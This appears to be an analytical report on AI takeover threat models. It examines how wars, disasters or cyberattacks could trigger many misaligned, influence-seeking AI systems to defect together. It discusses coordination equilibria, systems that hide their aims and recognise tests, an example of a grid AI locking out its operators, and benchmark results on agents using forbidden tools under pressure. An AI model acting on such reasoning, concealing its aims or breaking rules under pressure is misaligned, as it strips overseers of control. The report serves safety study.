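# Wars, disasters and cyberattacks as triggers for many AI systems defecting at once

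## The scenario and its terms

Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence expect the worst failure to come during a crisis, such as a war, natural disaster, large cyberattack or other shock that strains many institutions at once. In their scenario, businesses, governments and armies have come to rely on many AI systems, and many of those systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue something other than what their developers and users intend. For years the misalignment hardly shows, because the systems do their jobs. During the crisis, they fail or turn against human control at about the same time, when people are least able to fix the problem.

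The best-known version comes from *What failure looks like*, an online essay that Paul Christiano published in March 2019. Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment (getting AI systems to try to do what people want) and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The essay describes two catastrophes. In Part I, AI systems get better and better at hitting measurable targets, such as profit or reported crime, while the things people care about are gradually lost and human control fades without any dramatic event. The triggering crisis appears in Part II, which describes a sudden catastrophe.

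### The 2019 essay, step by step

Developers train a modern AI system by searching through an enormous number of candidate policies (a policy is whatever inside the system turns a situation into an action) and keeping the ones that score well. Suppose the search finds a policy that seeks influence for its own sake. It will also score well, because performing well leads developers to trust and deploy a system, which gives it influence. Developers therefore can't distinguish it from the intended policy by its score. Christiano calls such policies influence-seeking. An influence-seeking system tries to keep and extend its own influence, and it behaves well as long as doing so helps.

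Christiano writes that he does not know how often training would find influence-seeking policies. Many different goals would lead a capable system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target, so training may find influence-seekers more often than policies with the intended goal. But training changes policies a little at a time, and a policy may learn to do roughly the right thing while it is still too crude to benefit from influence-seeking. He doubts that this protection lasts, because once a system is sophisticated enough, a small push towards influence-seeking improves its score just as well as a slightly better grasp of the goal. He concludes that influence-seeking is very plausible by default. His argument rests on how training works in general, not on experiments.

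Testing does not easily remove influence-seeking systems, because if developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for a system that seeks influence. To suppress such systems, people need some advantage in knowledge over them. When people lose that advantage and rely on other AI systems to do the monitoring, those systems come from the same kind of training and may seek influence too.

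The systems spread because they are useful. They earn money for their owners and give advice good enough that people ask for more. Now and then one fails badly: an automated corporation disappears with the money, or a law-enforcement system starts seizing resources to avoid being decommissioned. People learn from these cases that a danger exists, but not how large it is, and the remedies are expensive. If society handles the small failures well, it may never see a medium-sized one, and so never get the warning that would justify the expense.

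Eventually society passes the point where it could recover from a joint failure of its automated systems. The quantity that runs out here is the recovery margin: how far people's ability to restore control exceeds the damage that such a failure could do. While the margin is comfortable, a system that misbehaves can expect people to catch it and take away what it has. Once the margin is gone, Christiano argues, influence-seeking systems have more to gain from controlling what is left after the catastrophe than from playing along, and they stop behaving as intended. (Commenters on the essay disputed this step, since the most influential systems would also have the most to lose.)

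Christiano gives the crisis itself only one sentence, which is very little for so large a claim. He writes that the catastrophe would probably occur during a period of heightened vulnerability, because that would be the first moment when recovery is impossible and because the period would produce local shocks that could trigger the failures.

A cascade follows, in which one failure causes others. A few automated systems fail in response to some local shock. Their failure worsens the disturbance, which puts other systems in situations unlike those in their training, a change that engineers call distribution shift. Those systems start failing too, and frightened people add mistakes of their own. For Christiano, this differs from the collapse of any other complicated and brittle arrangement because it leaves behind a set of powerful influence-seeking systems that are too sophisticated for people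 to get rid of.

Christiano's scenario does not strictly require a crisis. The same essay describes a version with no visible disaster, in which armies and bureaucracies become so automated that military leaders issue an order and nothing happens. In the comments, he lists war among the "exacerbating factors", along with very fast AI progress and people not paying attention. He asks readers to separate objections to these factors from objections to the claim that there is any risk at all.

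### Why each system would wait for the others

The 2019 essay does not explain what an AI system would wait for before defecting. A system has reason to defect once recovery is impossible, but recovery is impossible only if many systems fail together, which no single system can bring about. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023), a talk to an alignment workshop, gives part of an answer.

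The setting is a world in which AI systems run warehouses, factories and data centres, write the large majority of code, make most trades and would fight a war. People no longer follow the details, so they judge AI systems by results, and most of the monitoring of AI systems falls to other AI systems. Christiano does not regard this as a disaster in itself. Even in his optimistic futures there comes a point where the AI systems could take over if they all acted together, and in those futures they would not try. (If every system built with deep learning had turned on humanity at the time of the talk, he guessed, people would probably have been OK.)

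He gives two reasons why AI systems might try this. One is reward hacking, in which a system trained on measured results learns to corrupt the measurements. The most extreme way to do that is to disempower the people who could correct them. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a system that cares about something unrelated to its training objective performs well in training so that training will not change it.

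One rogue system is not generally a problem in this scenario, because other systems would oppose it or report it. Taking over is therefore a reasonable strategy for any one system only if the others will do the same. This gives two equilibria, in which no system gains by changing course alone. Either every system complies because the others would stop a defector, or every system defects because the others are defecting too and can no longer deter it. Christiano compares this to a human revolt or coup.

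Some invented numbers show how widespread compliance and mass defection can both be possible in the same world. Suppose there are 100 misaligned systems, and a takeover succeeds if 60 of them take part. If each system expects only five others to defect, all of them stay in line. If each expects 80 others to defect, all of them join. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, and the systems have the same goals in both cases. Now suppose a war ties up the police, engineers and security staff, so that 30 systems are enough. The systems' goals have not changed, but a much smaller wave of defections would now succeed. Christiano makes the general point that compliance becomes less stable as a joint takeover becomes easier.

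A "hot war" is his example of a shock that could move the world from the first situation to the second. War makes it harder for people to detect problems and intervene, and strange behaviour stands out less. He also describes how the shift could start without an outside shock. Some systems judge that a takeover would probably succeed and begin to act oddly. It then looks more as if people are losing control, which gives other systems a reason to join. Some systems may also deliberately tell others that it is time to act.

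An audience member asked whether this could happen in a single country first. Christiano replied that it depends on the systems' goals. Systems whose goals could be met by controlling one computer for thirty seconds would produce small, local failures, which would be valuable evidence. But if developers respond by training the small failures away, the systems may learn that minor misbehaviour never succeeds and that only misbehaviour too big to correct is worth trying. This is a worse version of the 2019 worry about warnings that never arrive, because here the developers' own repairs remove the warnings.

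### Malfunction and defection

The 2019 essay combines two kinds of failure. In one, systems stop behaving as intended because their incentives have changed. In the other, they fail because they meet conditions outside their training, which doesn't depend on incentives. In this report, defection means that a system deliberately stops acting as intended to gain or keep control against human wishes. Malfunction means that a system fails without any aim of escaping control.

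An AI system that manages an electricity grid could malfunction or defect when a war breaks out. If missiles destroy several substations and the sensor readings look like nothing in its training data, it might cut power to hospitals, which would be a malfunction. It would be defecting if it noticed that its operators were busy with the war, locked them out of the control room software and kept them out. For the first hour, the two might look much the same from outside.

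Malfunction and defection need different evidence. To find out whether AI systems malfunction in a crisis, engineers can put them in unfamiliar conditions, count the errors and study past accidents, without a theory of the systems' aims. The case for defection has to show that deployed systems have aims contrary to their developers', that they hold back while doing so serves those aims, and that they can recognise when it no longer does. Passing ordinary tests is weak evidence against defection, because a system of this kind would pass them. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano, in one of three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, said AI systems can become aware that they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour accordingly. This awareness makes concealed aims harder to rule out, but it does not show that a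 system has any.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, make nearly the same distinction in a study of how people might lose control of AI. They use "malfunction" for the whole class and divide it into misalignment and "pure malfunction". Only the second is malfunction in the sense used here. Their example of pure malfunction comes from GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. When asked about the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", a model explained the word "distribute" instead, not because it had a misaligned goal but because the string had hardly ever appeared in its training data. They argue that such failures would still occasionally occur if researchers solved alignment completely, because nobody can list faults that have not yet been discovered.

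That seems right, and it means that solving alignment would not entirely rule out the crisis scenario. But Stix and colleagues go on to suggest that once AI systems have enough access and capability to cause a loss of control, most paths eventually lead to one, because no one can guarantee that the chance of a triggering fault is zero. That chance may still be very small, and they don't estimate it. Their trigger is also a fault in the AI system, whereas Christiano's crisis comes from outside and may happen while the systems are working perfectly.

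Malfunction and defection also differ in what happens after the crisis. A grid system that malfunctioned won't resist when engineers come to repair it, but one that defected might. Christiano's unrecoverable ending therefore depends on some systems defecting, even if malfunctions do most of the early damage. A wave of malfunctions can also give influence-seeking systems an opening to defect by using up the margin for recovery.

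### Failing alike and acting together

Correlated failure means many systems malfunctioning or defecting at about the same time, whether or not they communicate. In coordinated defection, a narrower case, each system acts because it expects the others to act.

Half the staff of an office might be missing on a Monday because they all ate the same bad fish at Friday's lunch. Their absences are correlated, though no one coordinated them. The fish is a common cause, one event or shared feature that makes several people, or several systems, fail together. The staff might instead be on strike, each staying home because they expect enough colleagues to do the same, since a lone striker would lose the job. They may not have needed a meeting to organize this. If everyone understood that a missed payday would mean a walkout, the missed payday was enough to start one. It was a public signal, an event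 that all of them observed and knew the others had observed.

A war could be a common cause that pushes many AI systems into the same error. It could also be a public signal from which influence-seeking systems infer, without exchanging messages, that the others are about to act. Evidence that a war can cause shared errors does not show that it can trigger coordinated defection. Coordination also requires more of the systems, because each has to reason correctly about the others.

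### What Christiano claimed

The 2019 essay describes what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment, which Christiano defines in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan as an AI system trying to do what its users want it to do. In the essay's comments, he says his median outcome is that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. If alignment fails, and the failure takes the sudden form, he thinks it will probably come during a crisis, though he gives no number for this. He does not claim that crises make AI systems misaligned. In 2023 he put the probability of the takeover scenario in the "tens of percent" and added that, if the problems behind it are real, clear experimental evidence will probably come first.

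Christiano's main picture of failure has not always been the sudden one. He told Filan that by default the world "gradually drifts off the rails", much as a rich person might give instructions to subordinates and find that nothing ever quite gets done. He expected violent conflict if people pushed back hard. When Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in 2023 for *Paul Christiano*, he again began with a slow loss of understanding, but thought it reasonably likely that the failure at the end would be abrupt. He also gave war as a reason people would leave misbehaving systems running, since a country fighting an enemy's robot army cannot switch off its own.

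The scenario assumes broad deployment, which also depends on how fast AI improves. Christiano wrote in 2019 that with fast enough progress, the basic problems stay the same but occur "within an AI lab rather than across the world". A foreign war or an earthquake would then matter much less, because the relevant systems would all be in one company's data centres. His recent statements lean this way. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, written when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, Christiano (2026) saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, driven by AI systems that automate AI research. Two months later he told Patel (2026), in the second interview titled *Paul Christiano*, that without a slowdown there was a one-in-three chance that AI would be able to overthrow the government within a year. *OpenAI board member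 puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his figure for an actual takeover in that time. None of these figures is an estimate of how likely the crisis scenario is.

By late 2026, AI agents were writing much of the software and doing a growing part of the research at the companies that build them, while other businesses were adopting them more slowly. People still commanded the armies and ran the police, the courts and the power grids. AI systems that can recognise a test already exist, but the dependence on AI that would make a joint failure unrecoverable is at most partly in place.

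Two questions remain. Why would a crisis synchronise defection, and would it?

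## How a crisis reduces the chance of recovery

Christiano expects the catastrophe to come during a crisis partly because a crisis would be the first moment at which recovery is impossible. This follows if people's ability to restore control keeps shrinking, each crisis temporarily shrinks it further, and a crisis happens when little of that ability is left. If no crisis happens in the last months before the ability is gone, people lose it without one.

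### A model of the recovery margin

A simple model shows how much rests on that timing. It is only an illustration, with arbitrary units and round numbers.

Suppose the recovery margin is now 100 points and falls by g points a year as businesses, governments and armies hand more work to AI systems. Once it reaches zero, people could not recover from a joint failure even in calm times. Crises arrive at random, on average L a year. Each is short and lowers the margin by s points until it ends.

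While the margin is larger than s, people can still recover during a crisis. Once it is smaller than s, any crisis pushes it below zero. The margin needs s/g years to fall from s to zero, so there is a window of s/g years in which the next crisis, if one comes, brings the first unrecoverable moment. If no crisis comes in that window, the moment arrives in calm. For events that arrive at random, the chance of seeing none in the window is exp(−L × s/g), where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The chance that the first unrecoverable moment falls in a crisis is therefore

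1 − exp(−L × s/g)

Suppose s = 30, g = 10 and L = 0.5, which means one crisis every two years on average. The window lasts three years and the chance of a crisis during it is 78%, so Christiano is right on these numbers. If dependence on AI grows six times as fast (g = 60), the margin passes through the dangerous stretch faster. The window shrinks to six months and the chance falls to 22%, with crises equally common and severe. The chance is 50% when g is about 22.

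The formula contains L and s only as a product, which is the number of points that crises take off the margin in an average year, here 15. Christiano's claim therefore depends on how this reduction compares with the yearly reduction from growing dependence. If crises reduce the margin much less than dependence does, the first unrecoverable moment will probably come during a calm period. The same holds for a mixture of large and small crises, whose average yearly reductions add up.

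One crisis every two years is a high rate if a crisis means something like 2008. In *Cyber risk as systemic risk*, Danielsson, Fouché and Macrae (2016) used an international database of banking crises and found that a systemic financial crisis hits a member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, about once in 42 years. They thought even this rate was an overestimate. With L = 1/42 and the slower growth in dependence, the chance is 7%. Christiano has much more than banking crises in mind, and an attack on data centres in one country could disable services in another. But including more kinds of crisis mostly adds smaller ones, so the typical s falls as L rises.

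The speed of AI progress matters at least as much, and Christiano's recent forecasts allow for much faster progress than his 2019 essay did. If the margin fell from 100 to zero in one year, the chance of a crisis in the window would be 14%. His old argument about crises therefore fits poorly with his new timeline, at least for brief crises.

A long crisis is more likely to overlap with the window because it may already be under way when the window opens. If every crisis lasts nine months, adding that time to the length of the window raises the chance of a crisis during the window from 22% to 46% in the fast case. By late November 2026, the United States had been at war with Iran for about nine months. If AI progress is fast, the most worrying crisis is therefore a long war that has already started.

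The claim is strongest where people have partly succeeded in limiting their dependence on AI. Suppose governments stop dependence from growing when the margin is 20 points, and each crisis temporarily cuts the margin by 30 points. The margin then reaches zero only during crises, so every unrecoverable moment happens in one. With one crisis every two years on average, the chance of at least one such moment within a decade is over 99%. If governments had stopped the growth at 40 points, a crisis of that size would never make recovery impossible.

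Preventing crises gives only limited protection. In the slow case, crises bring the first unrecoverable moment forward by about a year and five months on average, and in the fast case by about three weeks. Christiano made a similar point in the comments on *What failure looks like*, where he worried about making "unity and stability seem like a solution rather than a stopgap".

### What the straight line leaves out

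The margin may not shrink steadily. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a formal model in which people who hand a task to AI lose the skill, and relearn it slowly because learning depends on the skill that remains. In the model, the skill collapses beyond a critical level of AI capability, and a society that had delegated for a decade would then need centuries of practice without AI to get it back. I would not rely on the figure of centuries, because it comes from an equation in which almost no skill means almost no learning. According to the paper, current evidence supports its rates of skill loss but not its thresholds. If such thresholds exist, the margin would shrink slowly for years and then drop, which would leave a short window and make a failure in calm times more likely.

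People may also not know how large the margin is. For example, a bank may list manual processing as its fallback if its AI system fails. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) calls a fallback "fictional" unless the organization staffs it, keeps people who can do the work without the AI, and practices it often. If the bank's fallback is fictional, a crisis could reveal that the bank lost its ability to process manually years earlier, and people would blame the crisis for the loss.

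The published idea closest to the recovery-margin model is the "accumulative" hypothesis in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She describes a series of smaller AI-related disruptions that weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Her illustrative graph shows partial recoveries along a worsening trend. The two models differ in what weakens society. Kasirzadeh attributes it to social harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, which don't require any AI system to have hidden aims. In the recovery-margin model, people's reliance on AI systems uses up the margin, even if the systems work perfectly throughout the decline.

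### An unrecoverable moment is only an opportunity

A margin below zero does harm only if enough AI systems fail or defect before the margin recovers.

This considerably weakens the argument from the first moment. Suppose that in the slow case, with its 78%, each crisis lasts three months, and that joint failures occur at a rate of one every two years whenever recovery is impossible, whether or not there is a crisis. The chance that one occurs during a crisis before the margin runs out for good is then only about one in six. Most often, the crises pass without a joint failure, and the systems are still doing their jobs when the margin runs out permanently. If a crisis makes joint failures ten times as frequent, the chance rises to nearly two in three.

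So Christiano's other reason, that a crisis produces shocks which could set off the failures, is the more important one. The exception is a world in which influence-seeking systems are waiting to act as soon as recovery becomes impossible. In that world, the first moment when recovery is impossible is the dangerous one, provided that the systems can recognise it.

The point of no return may not look like a disaster. *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* gives the example of a pandemic, which could pass separate points at which people can no longer limit its spread, the economy suffers a permanent setback, key institutions are lost and humanity dies out. People can lose the chance to prevent a harm well before it happens. With AI systems the gap could be long, because a margin below zero isn't visible while everything still works.

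### War, disaster and cyberattack

The model uses the same s for every crisis, but real crises damage different parts of people's ability to recover. The table gives rough judgements about a typical case of each kind of crisis.

| | War | Natural disaster | Large cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Secrecy and enemy deception hide odd behaviour | Sensors fail in the affected region only | Attackers can falsify the records that monitors use |
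| Communications | Jamming and cut cables, possibly for months | Local failures, for days or weeks | Networks fail, or staff stop trusting them |
| Repair crews | In uniform, in danger or busy | Busy, but outside crews can come | Few specialists, whom all the victims need at once |
| Spare capacity | The war effort uses it up | Scarce locally, available elsewhere | Machines survive, but backups may not |
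| Switching AI off | Possible, but costly in front of an enemy | Possible where staff can reach the machines | Attackers may control the software, but staff can still cut the power |

War probably reduces the chance of recovery more than disasters or cyberattacks do, and for longer. It is also the only one of the three in which leaving a misbehaving system switched on can be the rational choice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes the general problem that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but have no workable alternative to it. War makes the lack of an alternative much more damaging, as in Christiano's example of the robot army. But governments at war can also conscript engineers, seize equipment and impose hardship that voters would not accept in peacetime, all of which would help them regain control of an economy that AI systems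 had stopped serving.

A recent case suggests that removing an AI system during a war can take months. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to lift limits on the military use of its model Claude. The war with Iran began at the end of that month. Officials described the migration off Anthropic's products as fast-tracked, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August. According to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (Jeong, 2026), a Korean news report that cites the BBC, the work overran because Claude was built into several systems, and the Pentagon stopped using the company's products only in October, eight months after the designation.

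Eight months is a long time, given that Claude was not resisting, rival companies were eager to supply substitutes, and the order came from the top. But the episode shows how hard it is to do without one supplier, not how quickly users could shut off its AI. The Pentagon was trying to replace Claude without losing what it did. Had Claude turned against its users, they could have cut it off much faster and accepted the loss.

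A natural disaster reduces the chance of recovery less than a war or cyberattack does, except locally. Nobody is trying to make things worse, help can come from outside, and no enemy gains when people switch a system off. Some disasters might not reduce the chance of recovery at all, because an earthquake that cuts power to a data centre also limits the damage the AI systems there could do. The danger is greater when AI systems run the relief work, such as routing ambulances and rationing electricity, because people would die within hours if those systems were switched off.

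A cyberattack does the most damage to the tools people would use to notice and stop a misbehaving AI system. In Axios' *The Big One*, former US Defense Secretary Leon Panetta worries that attackers with AI tools could cut the power and disable the backups too, preventing a timely recovery. Jen Easterly, who used to run the US cybersecurity agency, says AI makes attacks harder to spot because they blend into normal operations. This would also help a defecting AI system, since investigators would first suspect a foreign state. But defenders commonly respond to an attack by disconnecting networks, which would cut off AI systems too. Kevin Mandia, the founder of the security firm Mandiant, expects a big attack to hit a few targets or one industry, because it makes no sense to use up the best weapons on everything. If he is right, a cyberattack alone would rarely reduce a whole country's chance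 of recovery by much.

These crises can also happen together. A war between well-armed states would probably bring cyberattacks, which are harder to recover from when cables are damaged and repair crews are missing. Bales (2025) argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that interacting harms can do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. He focuses on other harms, such as disinformation and concentrated wealth, and sets aside AI agents with unbounded goals, but the same reasoning applies here. Two crises that would each lower the chance of recovery by 30 points could easily lower it by 80 together.

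### Handing over decisions in an emergency

In the model, the points come back after each crisis, but in practice some may not, because people in an emergency also hand more decisions to AI. Wei Dai, commenting on *What failure looks like*, suggested that influence-seeking systems might welcome a catastrophe because people would voluntarily give them more power to deal with it.

The war with Iran is the best-documented recent case. In the first 24 hours, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that uses AI. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the total reached 13,000 after a month. Former officials told him that the AI-supported systems had largely worked as designed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI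 military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics raised the same concern about people keeping up with AI at a hearing with lawmakers and officials in Washington in September.

At a thousand strikes a day, or one every 86 seconds, people could still have checked each target by working in parallel. If a hundred teams had shared the work evenly, each would have had more than two hours per target, and planners could have prepared many of the targets before the war. The strike rate alone therefore doesn't show that people stopped deciding, but it does show that the number of decisions rose steeply while the number of qualified people can't have risen as fast. An officer can keep the formal power to approve each strike and still have less and less ability to disagree. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* emphasizes analysts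 who know when to question a machine's recommendation.

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer said the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. His remark is about the danger in general and does not establish that an AI system chose the school.

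Delegation to AI is also hard to reverse. When the Pentagon removed Claude, it expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI instead of giving Claude's tasks back to human analysts, so it still depended on AI.

Suppose that 10 of the 30 points each crisis takes never return, because people keep the emergency arrangements. With one crisis every two years, the margin then falls by an average of 15 points a year instead of 10, and it drops from 100 points to the danger level of 30 in under five years instead of seven. Each crisis would lower the margin permanently, even if everyone came through it safely. The figure of 10 points is a guess, and I know of no measurement to replace it.

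Some institutions already leave crisis decisions to AI. Bank treasuries, which make sure a bank has enough cash, are among the largest users of AI in banking. According to Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an AI system decides whether to protect the bank, and how fast, when a shock hits. For infrastructure such as power and water, *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) rejects both full automation and simple human override, and recommends a structured mixture of the two. That seems sensible, but the mixture has to keep working through a long crisis, when people are exhausted and the AI is faster than they are.

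### The double coincidence in finance

Economists have studied the closely related question of when a cyberattack on a bank becomes systemic, meaning that it harms the whole economy. Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, has argued since 2016 that this depends mostly on timing. In his view, a cyberattack becomes systemic only when it hits a financial system already under stress, which he calls the "double coincidence".

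In the 2016 article, Danielsson and colleagues imagine that a country's cash machines, or even its payment system, fail for several days. In normal times, people would recognise the failure as temporary, and it would only be costly and annoying. It might have been very different on 1 October 2008, when people were converting bank balances into cash and the eurozone and the UK may have been only hours from running out of notes. In 2026, Danielsson adds that in a crisis the officials who would respond are already in emergency meetings about something else. Creditors would also take a payment delayed by a broken computer as a sign that the bank is failing.

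*When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025), a study by economists at the New York and Richmond Federal Reserve Banks, uses 2020 records of payments between US banks to estimate the effects of a cyberattack that stops one of the five largest banks from paying. The damage to other banks would have been about 50% greater in late February and early March, when the pandemic hit the markets, than in the rest of the year. If banks responded by hoarding cash, the value of missed payments would have been nearly three times as high in March as in other months. The length of the attack mattered even more. A one-day attack would have left the other banks about $160 billion short, and a five-day attack about $1.5 trillion short, roughly nine times as much.

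If damage grows faster than in proportion to time, a crisis that only delays repair crews could make a survivable failure unsurvivable, even if it causes no new damage directly.

The 50% figure also offers a very rough check on the model's s. Suppose the damage that a joint AI failure could do grows steadily from nothing until, after ten years, it matches people's ability to recover. If a crisis made any such failure 50% more damaging, recovery in a crisis would become impossible after six years and eight months. That leaves a window of three years and four months, close to the three years in the slow case above. The check is weak because the 50% figure is about bank payments, and even there it is only an estimate, since no cyberattack has yet caused a systemic crisis in the United States.

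In an AI version of the crisis, a rescue would come more slowly than it did for the banks in 2020, or not at all. Eisenbach and colleagues find that the banks became less vulnerable again from the second week of March 2020, while the Federal Reserve was supplying them with large amounts of money. Central banks can create money in an afternoon, but no institution can train grid operators or set up working manual procedures that quickly.

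The parallel with financial crises is otherwise close, and it supports the recovery-margin model more than it supports Christiano's emphasis on the crisis. Danielsson and colleagues distinguish the trigger of a financial crisis from its root cause, which they consider to be excessive risk-taking. They regard triggers as mostly irrelevant to policy because there are so many. In the AI case, the root cause would be dependence on misaligned systems, and a war or an earthquake would be one of many possible triggers.

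Recovering from failures in normal times can also mislead people. Danielsson observes that each attack banks absorb seems to confirm that attacks of that size are manageable, until the same attack arrives in a crisis. Regulators could learn the same false lesson from an AI failure that engineers fixed within a day. A quick recovery in normal times is only weak evidence that people could recover from the same failure during a war.

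AI may make financial crises worse. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) conclude from a game-theoretic model that AI makes these crises faster and more severe. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund note, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) expect AI-enabled cyberattacks to pose risks that grow quickly and out of proportion to the attacks. Faster crises leave people less time to respond while the margin is low.

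### Which shocks are recoverable?

Around 2020, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo reread *What failure looks like* and found it "all very vague". He commented that the passage about cascading failures did not explain what the automated systems would be doing or "distinguish between recoverable and irrecoverable shocks". He asked whether AI systems would have to control armies for a joint failure to be irrecoverable, or whether basic infrastructure would be enough, and how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. He came to think the scenario less likely. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, agreed that the essay had few concrete details but still thought its second part was a good abstract description of what he was trying to prevent.

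Ngo's objection is a good one, and the model resolves part of it. A shock is unrecoverable when it exceeds the remaining margin, so the same blackout could be a nuisance in 2027 and end human control in 2035. The 2019 essay needed this distinction between the size of a shock and whether humans can recover from it.

But the model's points have no meaning outside the model, so we can't tell from it where zero would be in the real world. Eisenbach and colleagues could measure their shortfall in dollars. Giving the points a real-world meaning would require an answer to Ngo's question about armies and infrastructure. My guess is that control of either could be enough to prevent recovery. AI systems that controlled most of an army could stop people by force from repairing anything. AI systems that controlled only electricity, water and payments could not do that, but they might do so much damage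 in a few weeks that the people who knew how to repair things would be busy finding food. The number of weeks would depend on fuel stocks, spare transformers and how many people could still run a substation by hand, all of which a government could count.

The model does not cover Ngo's question about cooperation. It treats a joint failure as a single event that either happens or doesn't, and it does not explain why many separate systems would fail in the same week.

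## How pressure and unfamiliar conditions change what an AI system does

A crisis can make a single AI system misbehave in more than one way. Suppose a hospital orders its medicines through an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. The agent's goal is to keep the wards supplied. It may buy only from approved suppliers, and a pharmacist must approve any order above $10,000. On ordinary days it can reach its goal without breaking either rule, so its record doesn't show whether it would give up the goal or break a rule if it had to choose.

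### From a flood to a broken rule

Then a flood cuts off the region. Wards ask for a hundred times the usual quantity of antibiotics. The stock database stops updating, so the agent works from yesterday's figures, and the approval tool returns an error. The health ministry tells hospitals to ration, while the hospital's director tells the agent to buy everything it can find. These are all examples of distribution shift, which can cause mistakes even when the goal and the rules don't conflict. The agent might mistake the large order for a typing error and cancel it, or order the same drugs three times because it received no confirmation.

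Pressure can change what an AI agent does even if it understands its situation perfectly. Suppose an agent orders drugs for a hospital during a flood. The wards will run out in six hours, the approved suppliers have nothing left and the pharmacist does not answer, but an unapproved supplier has stock. The agent cannot both restock the wards and follow its rules. It could stop and alert someone, or buy the drugs anyway. Its choice depends on how it was trained to weigh finishing a task against obeying a rule, and its developers may never have tested that in anything like a flood. Distribution shift, meaning conditions unlike those in training, adds to the pressure, because every failed call to the approval tool uses up part of the six hours.

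The flood can also make rule-breaking less likely. An agent without a network connection can't buy from anyone, and a hospital that quickly authorises emergency suppliers removes the conflict between getting supplies and following the rules. People might welcome some rule-breaking, since a human buyer in the same position might use an unapproved supplier and explain later, but experimenters mostly count every breach as a failure.

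### A forbidden tool and twelve messages

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measures how often agents break a rule as pressure rises in steps. Each scenario gives the agent a task, a safe tool and a forbidden tool, either of which is supposed to finish the task. The instructions name the forbidden tool and describe the harm it would do. The safe tool then fails every time, with an error message attributing the failure to the software behind the tool and not to the agent's request. The agent can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool.

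After the first round, the agent receives up to twelve messages, each more pressing than the last. In one version, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour. In others, money or computing power runs short, oversight weakens, or the agent learns that it may gain authority or that its owners may replace it. The first messages are automated notices, and later ones come from increasingly senior people, up to board members. The agent gets up to twelve turns in each round, and the test ends if it uses the forbidden tool. Combining the 979 scenarios with the six kinds of pressure gives 5,874 tasks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and "self-proliferation", which covers actions such as an AI system copying itself.

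Across twelve models, agents used the forbidden tool in an average of 18.6% of tasks without pressure and 46.9% with it. The difference overstates the effect of pressure, because the tasks without pressure lasted one round and those with pressure lasted up to thirteen. Even if an agent's chance of breaking the rule stayed the same in every round, it would be more likely to break it at least once over more rounds.

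If an agent has a fixed chance p of using the tool in any round, its chance of using it at least once in thirteen rounds is 1 − (1 − p)^13. When p differs between scenarios, the overall chance is lower for the same average p, so the formula gives the most that repetition alone could produce. The table compares this limit with the results for five of the models.

| Model | One round, no pressure | Up to twelve pressure messages | Most that repetition alone could produce |
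|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | over 99% |

Only Gemini 2.0 Flash exceeds the limit, and the seven models missing from the table also stay below it. Its agent must have become more willing to break the rule in later rounds, because of either the messages or the repeated failures of the safe tool. Pressure probably affected the other eleven models, but the totals don't prove it. Agents often used the forbidden tool straight after a new message (in over 90% of cases for GPT-4o), and many gave the pressure as their reason. A control group that received twelve neutral reminders would show how much the content of the messages added.

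The total matters more to the hospital than the cause. A week-long flood gives the agent many rounds, regardless of what the messages contain.

When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools, more than 99% of the answers were no, so ignorance of the rules does not explain the results. Giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name, while leaving its function and the warnings unchanged, raised average use under pressure from 46.9% to 64.2%, and from 15.8% to 59.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Some models seem to recognise danger partly by familiar words, which is a poor defence in a crisis, when a harmful action may have a new name.

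### Pressure that nobody applies

PropensityBench applies pressure mostly through written messages. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) point out that an agent can also come under pressure without anyone pressing it, because its options run out as it works. They list as sources of pressure scarce resources (such as time, steps and money), friction (such as failing tools, missing information and rules too rigid for the situation), and urgent or emotional users. The first two closely match the agent's situation in the flood.

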